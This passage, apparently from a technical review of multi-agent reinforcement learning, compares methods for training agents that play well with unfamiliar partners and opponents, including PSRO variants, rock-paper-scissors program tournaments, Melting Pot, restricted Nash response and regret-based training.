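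The limited agents matched people well in their use of the side thrusters, but less well elsewhere. People held down the main engine for 562 milliseconds on average, compared with 353 for the limited agents and 98 for the ordinary ones. People's hold times also varied more than three times as much as the limited agents' did. People left both controls alone about 45% of the time. The ordinary agents came close to this figure, but the limited agents left both alone only 31% of the time. Slow reactions evidently explain some of how people play, but not differences in strategy.

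Simmons and colleagues then tested learners with new partners generated by four procedures. The table gives the learners' average returns with partners from the procedure used in their training and with partners from the other three. In population-based training, a group of agents learn by playing with one another.

| Training partners | Same procedure | Other procedures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-limited | 203.4 | 266.6 |
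| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| FCP | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| One partner learning alongside | 242.7 | 222.7 |

Simmons and colleagues conclude that only the learner trained with human-limited partners performs independently of how its partners were generated. But those partners were the hardest for every learner, which lowers the first figure in the top row and the second figure in all the others. Without them, the FCP learner's drop shrinks from about 48 points to 22, and the population-based training learner's from 35 to 10. The human-limited learner did about as well as either of these when both learners in the comparison met the same partners, of a kind neither had trained with. A study with 100 people is planned to test whether human-limited training helps with human partners.

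### Reusing experience for new best responses

Generating a population can also take many simulated games, because PSRO needs separate games to train each player's new best response. Joint Experience Best Response, proposed by Bighashdel and colleagues, plays the current mixtures against one another once, records what happens to every player, and computes all the new responses from that recording. This halves the number of training games with two players and saves more with more players. It doesn't reduce the number of games needed to fill in PSRO's payoff table.

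The drawback is that the recording contains only moves that the current mixtures make. A best response may depend on other moves, and the recording contains no evidence about how those would turn out. This hardly mattered in Kuhn poker, where the recorded games covered the whole game. In the larger Leduc poker, the new method stalled at a more exploitable solution than PSRO's, which kept improving.

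Bighashdel and colleagues tried several remedies in Leduc poker. The most cautious lets a new policy depart from the current mixture only where the recording contains enough examples. This prevents bad guesses but also blocks many useful discoveries, and it still performed much worse than PSRO. Making players act at random 10% of the time helped moderately, but doing so more than 40% of the time gave worse results than no exploration.

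The best remedy was to let each player use the response it was currently learning for about half of its moves, so that the recording covers the situations the new response is likely to reach. Over 100 iterations, this came close to PSRO's accuracy with 1 million training games instead of 2 million. Using ordinary PSRO in every tenth iteration matched PSRO's accuracy and raised the total to about 1.1 million games. The version with targeted exploration also performed about as well as PSRO in three simulated movement games. All the results are averages over only three runs.

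The drawback of exploration is that each player learns to answer a slightly different opponent from the one in the mixture. For two-player zero-sum games, Bighashdel and colleagues show that no player can gain more than ε + 2Rδ by switching policies at the end, where δ is the share of exploratory play, R is the range of possible payoffs and ε is the error in each best response. At δ = 0.5, the best-performing setting, this bound is at least R, and no player could gain more than R anyway.

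The argument for the bound also works only if a player decides once per game whether to explore, but in the procedure the player decides at every move. With δ = 0.1 and ten moves, it follows its usual policy throughout in only about 35% of games. The loss can therefore exceed the bound, which leaves the experiments as the evidence for the method.

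## Performance against opponents outside the training population

A learner may later meet an opponent from outside its training population, however that population was generated. The 43 rock-paper-scissors programs are a good test of how well it plays against such opponents. Many programmers wrote the competition entries independently, so the entries probably have less in common than agents trained by a single algorithm.

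### Average return and worst loss

A poor player can look good when judged by average return against the population alone, or by loss to its most damaging opponent alone. Random play loses only about one point per match to its most damaging opponent, but it wins almost nothing. Russrocker4 has the eighth-highest average return, 172 points, but loses 530 to its most damaging opponent.

Lanctot and colleagues therefore subtract the worst loss from the average. Greenberg scores 284.50 on this combined measure, and Iocaine Powder, the winner of the first competition, scores 250.00. Random play scores −0.96 and Russrocker4 scores −357. Weighting the two terms equally is a simple default, and another application might need different weights.

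### Testing on ten held-out programs

The main test of generalisation used a recurrent network trained with IMPALA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When the network trained against a random program from the full population of 43 in each episode, it learned to win about 220 points per match against that population. Lanctot and colleagues then trained it on 33 programs and tested it on the other ten, repeating this with 50 different choices of the ten. It won only 120 to 130 points per match against the held-out programs. These were on average about as easy to exploit as the whole population, so the network won less mainly because it had not trained against them.

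Much of the training still carried over to new programs. The network scored well above the reinforcement learners that practised only against copies of themselves, which averaged at most 18 points against the population. Learners trained separately against each program won 420 points on average. The network fell about 200 points short of that even against familiar programs, and almost 300 short against new ones, so unfamiliarity accounts for only about a third of the shortfall on new programs.

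Lanctot and colleagues also added a second training task, in which the network had to identify the program it was facing. A held-out program has no correct label in the training set, so any benefit against it must come from what the network learns by distinguishing the training programs. The task raised the return against held-out programs by 15.8 points per match after 50,000 episodes and by 11.1 after 175,000, with larger gains when the task had more weight in training. If these figures are running averages, as the description suggests, the gain late in training was only about 8 points.

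The move-prediction network described earlier was trained on games among 30 of the programs, and it also did worse with programs outside that set. The table shows the effects of an unfamiliar program and an unfamiliar opponent separately, averaged over ten random choices of the 30.

| Program whose move the network predicts | Playing a training program | Playing a held-out program |
| --- | --- | --- |
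| Training program | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| Held-out program | 57.8% | 55.7% |

The network's accuracy falls by more than 11 percentage points when the program whose move it has to predict is unfamiliar, but changes by only about two when that program's opponent is unfamiliar. When both programs are new, the network keeps more than 60% of its advantage over guessing.

### PopRL

PopRL, the strongest learner that Lanctot and colleagues trained, uses the same recurrent network and naming task, but two copies train at the same time. In each episode, a copy faces the other copy with probability p and otherwise faces one of the 43 programs, drawn uniformly, so the naming task has 44 possible answers. Each copy learns to exploit mistakes by playing the programs, while the other copy searches for weaknesses in its play. The design draws on restricted Nash response, a method for limiting the losses that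 come from exploiting an opponent.

With the best settings, PopRL averaged 258.00 points and lost 10.98 to its worst opponent, for a combined score of 247.02. This puts it just behind Iocaine Powder and well behind Greenberg.

However, PopRL trained against the same 43 programs that determine its score. The result shows that one network can combine a high average with a small worst loss against opponents it trained against, but it is weak evidence of performance against new ones. The 120 to 130 points from the held-out test are better evidence of that, though they come from a simpler learner.

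### Players that never trained on the programs

Lanctot and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, without further training. They gave it a short description of the game and the moves so far, and it predicted the opponent's next move. The player made the move that beats the predicted one. It averaged 201.0 points and lost at most 45.8 to any one opponent, for a combined score of 155.2. Only three of the 43 programs scored higher.

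About two-thirds of this return came from six very simple programs, including one that always plays rock and one that rotates through the three moves. The model lost on average to 15 programs. Model size mattered mostly against strong opponents. A version with 1 billion parameters averaged 177 points, but it lost 121 points to Greenberg and 144 to Iocaine Powder, while the largest version lost 40 and 29.

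A much simpler method did almost as well. It chooses among the three moves and six rules, such as repeating the opponent's last move or playing the move that beats it. During the match, it shifts towards the choices that would have worked best recently. The best version averaged 164.8 points and had a combined score of 148.5. It won about 40 points more per match than the recurrent network won against held-out programs, even though it had not trained on any of the 43 programs. Testing a few general hypotheses during the match therefore worked better than training against 33 other programs. The comparison slightly favours the simple method, because this version was the best of 16 on the same test.

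Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, tried to produce better players by having a language model write them. Their method, CSRO, follows PSRO but replaces reinforcement learning with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each of 20 iterations, the model reads the current opponents' code, or a description of it, and writes a Python program to beat them. They used the competition programs only for testing.

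| Player | Average return | Worst loss | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| PopRL | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| CSRO, best version on average | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| PSRO with IMPALA | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

None of these players has ranked above Greenberg, which is more than 20 years old. The best single CSRO program averaged 238.3 points, which would place it between Iocaine Powder and Phasenbott. But it was selected as the best of 68 runs on this same test, so its score probably overstates how well it would do against other programs. The highest combined score in any run was 155.9.

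That program resembles Greenberg in design. It runs 32 predictors at once, scores each by its recent accuracy, and weights their votes by the fifth power of the score. A past success counts half as much toward a predictor's score after about 46 rounds, so the program can adapt quickly. One predictor assumes that the opponent is modelling the program with the method that currently best predicts the opponent, and it predicts the opponent's move on that basis.

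A stronger search for best responses did not improve exploitation. When Hennes and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly mutates and selects programs, the average return fell to 50.5 and the worst loss fell to 25.2. They attribute the lower return to PSRO's equilibrium mixture, which gives little weight to weak opponents, so programs gain little during the search by exploiting them. Programs that Gemini wrote without any information about opponents averaged 135 points, more than the recurrent network won against held-out programs, but lost 614 to the opponent they did worst against.

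Greenberg's lead also applies only to this population. In *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments among 54 other rock-paper-scissors agents. When they changed the set of opponents, a different method came first, and the rank correlation between the agents' rankings before and after the change was 0.65.

### Strategies evolved for capture the flag

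In rock-paper-scissors, correctly predicting the opponent's move is enough to win the round, but other games also require skill in carrying out a reply. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied a capture-the-flag game in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, in which two teams of three boats try to take each other's flag. A language model repeatedly rewrites a strategy program of 500 to 1,700 lines, and the programs that do best in simulated games become the starting points for further changes.

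Their system, FAMOU, adds three features to this process. It puts each new champion into the set of opponents, doubles the weight of the opponent that the champion does worst against, and checks promising programs over 20 games per opponent instead of three. The longer check matters because three-game scores had almost no correlation with scores from longer tests (0.11).

Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two systems that lack these features, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. All three started from the same four handwritten strategies. The table gives win rates against five familiar opponents and five held-out ones, averaged over three runs.

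| System | Language model | Familiar opponents | Held-out opponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69% | 31% |
| FAMOU | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 53% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 26% |

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve did best against familiar opponents but won only about half as often as FAMOU against new ones. All the systems faced the same ten new opponents, so even if these were harder than the familiar ones, that wouldn't explain the difference between the systems. A FAMOU strategy also came first in the hardware round-robin and third in simulation at a 2026 competition, against strategies its developers didn't know.

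It is less clear why FAMOU generalises better. Li and colleagues suggest that the growing set of opponents reduces overfitting, which is plausible. But FAMOU also used more computation, because the comparison fixed the number of iterations and not the number of games. When the researchers removed one feature at a time, the overall score fell by 0.07 to 0.14, but each test was a single run, and full FAMOU runs with the same language model had a standard deviation of 0.11. Removing all three features also lowered the score less than removing only the longer check, so the tests don't reliably show which feature matters.

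### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a general protocol for testing agents with unfamiliar players. Developers can train agents without limit in a game's physical environment, called the substrate. The test then adds a background population of players that the agents have never met. A substrate and its background population together make a scenario. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, including competitive, cooperative and mixed games.

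In each scenario, the trained agents fill some of the places and background players fill the rest. The score is the average return of the trained agents only. In visitor mode, the trained agents are the minority and may have to adapt to the background players' habits. In resident mode, they are the majority, and the scenario tests whether they still cooperate with each other when a few of the players are unfamiliar. The tester draws the agent for each place independently, so a developer can't assign fixed roles in advance. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse with new players than agents trained on their own reward.

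A 2023 contest showed that using hidden players doesn't guarantee a good test of adaptation. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight of 23 teams beat the best earlier baseline over 51 held-out scenarios. The winning entry was a set of hand-coded policies, one for each of the four substrates, that could tell the team's own agents from background players. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only background player and then shared its territory. This is good play by the contest's measure, but it requires almost no understanding of the background player. The organisers had wanted to reward cooperation, and they concluded that they should also have measured the effect on background players.

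The held-out scenarios were also less new than they appeared. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that these scenarios resembled the 22 public ones available to teams more than intended. For ten days, teams could also revise their agents after seeing scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios.

### Recognition and reply

A learner can do badly against a new opponent because it misjudges how the opponent plays, or because it has no good reply. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) gives an example of misjudgement. An agent based on the language model GPT-4o played rock-paper-scissors against a program that copies the player's previous move, but the agent often concluded that the program was playing the move that beats that previous move. An agent with this belief loses every time, even though its replies are correct for the opponent it has in mind. After playing rock, for example,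 it expects paper and plays scissors, but the program plays rock and wins. The same agent did well against this program when the agent used Llama 3 instead of GPT-4o.

The opposite failure, recognising a policy but being unable to respond to it, is more likely in games that require practised skills. For example, a learner could recognise the PopGen test partner that never serves soup and still fail if it had never learned to serve.

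Held-out returns alone can't separate these failures, but stored specialists can help. Let ν be a new opponent, V_ν the return of a best response to it, π the learner's policy, and πₖ the specialist for training opponent k. The learner's regret then splits into two parts:

V_ν − J(π, ν) = [V_ν − maxₖ J(πₖ, ν)] + [maxₖ J(πₖ, ν) − J(π, ν)].

The first bracket is the loss that remains even with the best stored reply, and the second is the loss from not playing that reply. Suppose a best response would win 400 points from a new program, the best stored reply wins 300, and the learner wins 120. Then 100 points of the regret come from missing replies and 180 from failing to find or use the best stored one. Some of the 180 may be unavoidable, because even an optimal learner needs time to identify its opponent. The second bracket can be negative if the learner combines what it knows into a policy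 that does better than any single stored reply.

The split assumes that the learner could play like the specialists. If the network is conditioned on the mixture, as in simplex-NeuPL, the tester can check this more directly by putting all the prior weight on one training opponent at a time and seeing whether any of the resulting policies beats the new opponent. If one does, the network already has a good reply but fails to select it.

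To estimate V_ν, the tester must train a new specialist against the held-out opponent. Melting Pot includes such agents, called exploiters, which train directly on the test scenarios. Without an estimate of V_ν, flat returns like those in the ICRL4AHT benchmark are hard to interpret. Lanctot and colleagues have already trained separate learners against each of the 43 programs. Testing each learner against the other 42 programs would show how much of the recurrent network's shortfall comes from missing replies.

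Some tests are designed to isolate how well a learner recognises its opponent. In the poker experiments with MIX, at least one counter-strategy the learner already knew worked against each new opponent, so a learner that failed had probably not recognised which one to use. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to a known next move is obvious, so prediction accuracy measures most of what the learner needs. Deng and colleagues use this to set an upper bound on the payoff a player loses, based on the difference between the move probabilities it predicts and those observed in the opponent's play. A player can calculate this bound during a match.

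The prediction results suggest that the recurrent network could have recognised more. A player that predicts 56% of moves correctly and always counters the predicted move would win about 340 points per match, if its errors were split evenly between draws and losses. The recurrent network won 120 to 130 points per match against held-out programs. But the 56% was measured in games between the programs, and many of them change their play when an opponent starts to counter it. Measuring prediction accuracy in the learner's own games would show how much of the gap is due to this reaction.

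## Protection against a wrong belief about the opponent

A learner that exploits its opponent acts on a belief about who that opponent is. The belief may put the wrong weights on the right set of possible opponents, or it may leave out the actual opponent. Wrong weights reduce the learner's reward by a limited amount, but leaving out the actual opponent can lose the learner most of the reward it could have received.

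### The cost of wrong weights

Suppose the true mixture is σ, but the learner plays a best response to another mixture τ of the same opponents. The total variation distance between the two is

d = ½ Σₖ |σ(k) − τ(k)|,

the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. If all returns lie within a range of width R, moving this much probability changes the expected return of a fixed policy by at most Rd.

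Let π_σ and π_τ be best responses to the two mixtures. The learner's loss from using the wrong one is

J(π_σ, σ) − J(π_τ, σ) = [J(π_σ, σ) − J(π_σ, τ)] + [J(π_σ, τ) − J(π_τ, τ)] + [J(π_τ, τ) − J(π_τ, σ)].

The first and last brackets are each the difference between one policy's returns under the two mixtures, so neither exceeds Rd. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π_τ is a best response to τ. The loss is therefore at most 2Rd.

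The loss can be this large in the two-object task. A learner that thinks both kinds of partner are equally likely has no reason to prefer either object. If it always takes the first object and 70% of partners do the same, it succeeds 30% of the time instead of the 70% it would get by always taking the second. Here R is 1 and d is 0.2, so the loss of 0.4 equals the bound.

The bound is often much looser. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a learner who puts the probability of a cooperator at 0.05 never probes and scores 32 points. If the true probability is 0.2, the optimum is 34.4, so the wrong belief lowers the score by 2.4 points. Returns in that game range from 13 to 50, and the bound allows a loss of 11.1.

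### Opponents left out of the prior

The derivation uses only returns against members of the population, so the bound doesn't cover opponents outside it. Adding an outsider to the population with zero weight in τ doesn't help, because if the learner then meets only that opponent, d is 1 and the bound is 2R, which is more than any policy can lose.

Bayes' rule can't correct the omission during play, because it only multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result, so a policy with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the opponent does.

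Suppose the learner in the prisoner's dilemma considers only the cooperator and tit for tat, but meets grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. The learner probes by defecting in round 1 and cooperating in round 2. The opponent defects in round 2, so the learner concludes that it faces tit for tat and keeps cooperating. In round 3 the opponent defects again, which neither the cooperator nor tit for tat would do, so Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero. A learner that continues to assume tit for tat finishes with 6 points, whereas cooperating until the last round would have earned 32.

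Even a tiny positive prior for grim trigger would have fixed this, because the second defection rules out the other two. A small prior takes longer to overcome when the evidence is noisier. If each observation doubles the odds, an opponent with a prior of one in a million reaches even odds after about 20 observations. But no list of candidate opponents contains every way of playing a large game, so several methods instead limit the damage from a false belief.

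### Restricted Nash response

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, but it may not take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. A best response to a model of the opponent exploits that model but has no such guarantee if the real opponent plays differently. Restricted Nash response, which Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced in 2007, gives a range of policies between these extremes.

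The learner assumes that its opponent follows the model μ̂ with probability p and is otherwise free to choose the most damaging policy ν. It then maximises

p J(π, μ̂) + (1 − p) min_ν J(π, ν).

When p = 0, the solution is an equilibrium policy, and when p = 1, it is a best response to the model. For any p above zero, no policy with an equally good worst case earns more against the model than the solution does, since such a policy would have a higher total.

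Take one round of rock-paper-scissors, with a model that plays rock 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each. There are three solutions, depending on p:

| Confidence in the model | Policy | Return against the model | Worst-case loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p below 5/9 | Each move one third | 0 | 0 |
| p between 5/9 and 5/6 | Rock one third, paper two thirds | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| p above 5/6 | Always paper | 0.40 | 1 |

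The middle policy earns two thirds of the maximum against the model, with one third of the risk. PopRL bases its mix of training opponents on this method.

### Safe exploitation

Restricted Nash response accepts some possible loss. Safe exploitation instead requires that the learner's expected total never fall below what equilibrium play guarantees, so the learner may risk only the expected value its opponent has already given up through mistakes.

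Let v be the value of one round of a repeated zero-sum game. The learner starts with a budget of zero, and in each round it may use any policy whose worst-case expected payoff is at least v minus the budget. It then adds to the budget its policy's expected payoff against the opponent's actual move, minus v. The budget can never become negative, and after T rounds the expected total payoff is Tv plus the remaining budget. Lucky wins don't increase the budget, because the expected payoff averages over the learner's own random choices.

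In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this rule allows no exploitation. Every move earns the same against uniformly random play, so an opponent cannot make a mistake that adds to the budget. The only safe strategy is to play uniformly at random throughout, which gives up the points that Greenberg wins from the competition programs.

The result changes if the opponent can also pass, which gives the learner a point. After one pass, the learner has a budget of 1 and can play paper with certainty. If the opponent plays scissors, the budget falls to 0 and the learner returns to random play. A player willing to take a limited risk can also start with a positive budget, say 10 points per match, which is then the most it can lose on average.

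Both methods depend on the guarantee that equilibrium play gives in a zero-sum game. Cooperative games have no comparable guarantee, because a sufficiently unhelpful partner can make every policy fail.

### Letting an adversary choose the weights

A more modest aim is protection against every mixture of a known population. Villin and colleagues call their approach minimax-Bayes: an adversary chooses the weights while the policy trains. It rests on a saddle-point result, which they adapt from earlier work on uncertain environments:

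max_π min_σ J(π, σ) = min_σ max_π J(π, σ).

Whether the learner or the adversary commits first makes no difference to the value. The proof treats a random policy as a mixture of deterministic ones, which makes the expected return linear in the learner's mixture and linear in the adversary's weights. The classical minimax theorem then applies. There is a policy π* and a mixture σ* such that

J(π, σ*) ≤ J(π*, σ*) ≤ J(π*, σ)

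for every other policy π and mixture σ.

The first inequality implies that π* is a best response to the worst weights, σ*. But a best response to σ* may not have the same guarantee as π*, so finding σ* and training against it isn't enough. In the two-object task, the worst weights are equal and every policy is a best response to them, but only the policy that picks each object half the time guarantees a success rate of 0.5.

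The linearity argument assumes that the learner fills only one place in the game. It can fail when two copies of the learner play together and randomise separately. For example, if the copies must take different objects, they always fail when both follow the same deterministic plan, but succeed half the time when each tosses a coin. Villin and colleagues include games between copies. During training, they use slightly older versions of the policy for the other copies so that these behave more like fixed partners.

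Their algorithm starts from equal weights and an untrained policy, then repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the policy's return with each partner.
2. Shift the weights towards partners with low returns, keeping them non-negative with a sum of one.
3. Update the policy to raise its average return under the current weights.

At the end, the algorithm returns a policy picked at random from those produced during training. To minimise regret instead, step 2 is changed to shift the weights towards partners with whom regret is high. This requires estimating the best possible return with every partner, which takes a lot of compute because each estimate needs a separate training run.

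If some partner makes scoring impossible, the return-minimising adversary can put all the weight on that partner, and the policy learns nothing. Villin and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that, with every partner, at least two policies earn different returns. This condition is weak, because the clumsy partner from the two-object task satisfies it and still dominates the worst-case solution.

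### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

The ten-round prisoner's dilemma shows how much the choice of criterion matters. A learner that maximises its worst-case return must never probe, because any probe lowers its total against tit for tat below 32. It therefore earns 32 against either opponent, although it could earn up to 50 against the cooperator.

| Plan | Regret against the cooperator | Regret against tit for tat |
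| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate until the last round | 18 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate, then act on what was seen | 2 | 1 |
| Defect twice, then act on what was seen | 0 | 3 |

To minimise its highest regret, the learner chooses the second plan with probability 3/4 and the third with probability 1/4, which gives a regret of 1.5 against either opponent. Compared with the cautious plan, it scores 1.5 points less against tit for tat and 16.5 more against the cooperator. The adversary's worst weights for the learner are equal weights on the two opponents. These are also the weights at which a Bayes-optimal learner loses the most from not knowing which opponent it faces, again 1.5 points.

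The ranking reverses when the opponent is outside the population. Against grim trigger, the cautious plan still earns 32, while the regret-minimising mixture earns 6.25 if the learner still believes that it faces tit for tat. Low regret over a population protects against wrong weights on its members, but not against opponents who punish the probe more harshly than any member does.

### Guarantees for partners not seen in training

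A guarantee for new partners requires an assumption about how they resemble the training partners. Villin and colleagues measure the distance between two partners by adding up the differences in their action probabilities for each situation, then taking the largest total across situations. If every new partner is within ε of a training partner, the lowest return with the new partners is below the lowest return in training by at most an amount that grows with εT², where T is the number of steps. A similar bound holds for the highest regret.

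The total return grows only in proportion to T, so the guarantee is empty unless ε is small compared with 1/T. In a 1,000-step game, the new partner's action probabilities would have to match a familiar partner's to within a fraction of a percentage point in every situation. Tit for tat and grim trigger are as far apart as two policies can be on this measure, even though they behave identically towards a player who never defects. The bound is also no stronger for the average return, because all the new partners might resemble the most difficult old one.

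Villin and colleagues tested the method in a three-round prisoner's dilemma with nine training partners and 512 new ones, each within ε = 0.5 of a training partner. Mutual cooperation earns 4 points per round. The theoretical allowance exceeds 11 points, while the most cautious policy guarantees only 3 points in training, so the theory provides no guarantee here.

The guarantees held up well in practice. Training to maximise the worst-case return gave a lowest return of 3.00 with the new partners, compared with 2.48 after training on equal weights. Training to minimise regret gave the smallest worst-case regret, 4.35 compared with 5.63.

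The cautious policy had a worst-case regret of 9.00, more than the 5.20 of random play. Two copies that always defect would also have a regret of 9.00, because each earns 3 points instead of 12. The adversary had concentrated on a partner who always defects, so the policy could not learn how to treat a cooperative one. Villin and colleagues note that another policy might match the cautious policy's worst case and do better in other cases.

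### Results in a cooking game

The same researchers trained recurrent networks in two kitchens of Melting Pot's cooking game. Each method trained for 40 million steps with the same ten partners, which differed in how much they valued the other player's rewards and how strongly they avoided negative ones. The table gives results, averaged over three runs, with ten partners from a separate training run and with Melting Pot's own background players.

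| Training weights | New partners, average | New partners, lowest | New partners, highest regret | Melting Pot, average | Melting Pot, lowest | Melting Pot, highest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen to minimise return | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 | 273.8 | 224.9 | 118.0 |
| Chosen to maximise regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 | 206.8 | 148.7 | 187.1 |
| Equal | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 | 171.8 | 106.3 | 228.1 |
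| Copies of the learner only | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 | 101.2 | 29.0 | 293.4 |

Both adversarial methods beat equal weights on every measure, including the average. They also had higher averages with the training partners, at 266.9 and 232.0 compared with 209.7 for equal weights. Robustness cannot explain the higher training averages, because fully successful training with equal weights would maximize that average. The equal-weights learner had evidently not finished learning, and in one kitchen its worst-case return during training stayed close to zero.

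Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing weights act as a curriculum. The experiment is good evidence that adversarial weights can speed up learning, but it can't show how much performance a fully trained learner loses by guarding against the worst case. Villin and colleagues also suspect that inaccurate estimates of the best responses limited the regret version's performance.

### Training partners that maximise regret

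An adversary that only reweights a fixed population can't expose a weakness that no member exploits. ROTATE, the system by Wang and colleagues, lets the adversary create new partners. It alternates between two phases:

1. Keep the learner fixed and train a new partner, along with a best response to it, so that the learner's regret with this partner is high.
2. Add the partner to a store of all earlier ones, then train the learner with partners drawn uniformly from the store.

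Maximising regret alone can produce partners that play badly for the team. Suppose a partner can play X, which earns the team 5 points whatever the learner does, or Y, which earns 1 point if the learner plays A and nothing if it plays B. The learner has no regret with X, so an adversary that maximises regret picks Y, the worse move for the team. ROTATE's adversary therefore maximises regret plus λ times the partner's return with its best response. In this example, any λ above 1/4 makes X the better choice for the adversary. In general, a larger λ raises the partner's guaranteed competence.

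A partner can pass this test and still sabotage the learner by becoming useless in any situation that only the learner reaches, as BRDiv's partners can. ROTATE discourages this by measuring both regret and competence starting from situations reached with the learner as well as those reached with the best response.

Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-round game that either player could end with a loss. When the adversary's objective included only regret from the start of the game, its partner was almost certain to end the game this way in over a third of the possible situations, whereas ROTATE's partner almost never did.

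They then compared ROTATE with six other methods in foraging and five Overcooked kitchens, using 9 to 13 competent partners that the learners had not met. The table compares ROTATE over six runs with one of these methods, which trains against partners that minimise the learner's return. Average returns are measured in foraging as the percentage of food eaten and in Overcooked as game points. The lowest return is given as a share of the estimated best possible return with that partner.

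| Task | ROTATE, average | Return-minimising partners, average | ROTATE, lowest | Return-minimising partners, lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 89.5 | 19.0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Cramped room | 175.1 | 107.9 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Asymmetric advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Counter circuit | 83.2 | 64.6 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Coordination ring | 115.5 | 77.9 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Forced coordination | 107.0 | 36.3 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

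ROTATE had the highest average return of the seven methods on every task except asymmetric advantages. Training against return-minimising partners did best on that task, because each cook can make soup without help, but came last in foraging and forced coordination, where players need each other. Its worst-case return was also lower than ROTATE's on five of the six tasks. Training against saboteurs teaches a learner little about working with a difficult but competent partner.

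This is consistent with the cooking results above, because Villin and colleagues' adversary could choose only among partners already trained to cook, whereas this one could create partners that prevented any success.

It is less clear how much ROTATE's protection against sabotage contributes to its performance. When Wang and colleagues measured regret only from the start of the game but kept the competence term, the gap to full ROTATE narrowed on four of the six tasks. Removing the store of earlier partners lowered returns on every task except the asymmetric advantages task.

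### Three kinds of response in a team game

*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) compares these criteria in a competitive team game. Three attackers search for a flag that is in one of three places, and two defenders know which one. Each location, together with the defence used there, corresponds to an opponent identity. The attackers have an estimate of each location's probability, but the defenders may be able to influence the true probabilities.

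A Bayesian response maximises the average payoff under the estimated probabilities. A worst-case response maximises the lowest payoff over all locations, and a minimax-regret response minimises the highest regret. Aggarwal and How object that a worst-case response may concentrate on the hardest location, however unlikely, and so do badly in ordinary conditions. Minimax regret has a related weakness if the location with the highest regret is rare.

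One approach minimises regret over plausible probabilities only. If the estimated probabilities of a group of locations add up to at most δ, their total must stay at or below δ, but the rest of the probability can move freely. In a small example with estimates of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, ordinary minimax regret puts 39% of its probability on an action that suits only the rarest case. With δ = 0.15, the restricted version drops that action.

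The trained comparison used estimates of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.55 and again set δ to 0.15, so only the first location had a limit. A capture was worth 1 and a failure −1. The table shows the average differences between the restricted regret method and three alternatives against three fixed defences, over 24 matched sets of training runs. It covers only plausible probabilities, and a negative number in the regret column favours the restricted method.

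| Alternative | Difference in highest regret | Difference in average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian | −0.183, −0.146, −0.155 | +0.001, −0.006, +0.009 |
| Minimax regret over all probabilities | −0.628, −0.039, −0.059 | +0.349, +0.029, +0.056 |
| Worst-case payoff over plausible probabilities | +0.013, +0.033, +0.005 | +0.041, +0.028, +0.051 |

The restricted method had a lower maximum regret than the Bayesian response against all three defences, with no measurable loss of average payoff. Part of this advantage may come from mixing, because the Bayesian response was a single trained policy while the robust methods could combine several.

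Against the first defence, the large gap to unrestricted minimax regret supports the objection about rare cases. In one run that Aggarwal and How examined, the unrestricted method trained mostly on the rarest location and had high regret at the two common ones.

The restricted method had no clear advantage in regret over the worst-case method. But the worst-case method already ignored implausible probabilities, so the experiment doesn't test the fully pessimistic response that the objection is about. On a second map, designed to show a difference between the two methods, the restricted method lowered the highest regret by 0.065 and raised the average payoff by 0.026, but lowered the worst-case payoff by 0.044.

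### The price in ordinary conditions

The usual reply is that the objection applies to an adversary with too much freedom. To limit that freedom, ROTATE requires partners to be competent, and Aggarwal and How require probabilities to be plausible. Measuring regret instead of return also removes the adversary's incentive to concentrate on opponents with whom nobody can do well.

For the ten-round prisoner's dilemma we can calculate the price exactly. The table gives expected totals for different probabilities p of meeting the cooperator.

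| p | Bayes-optimal | Minimax regret | Worst-case return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 34.4 | 34.1 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 47.9 | 46.7 | 32 |

A learner that minimises regret earns at most 1.5 points less than one that knows p, while one that maximises its worst-case return can earn up to 18 points less. A learner that knows only that p lies between 1/17 and 1/2 can do as well as one that knows p exactly, because defecting once, then cooperating, and then acting on the reply is optimal throughout that range.

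## Populations that contain other learners

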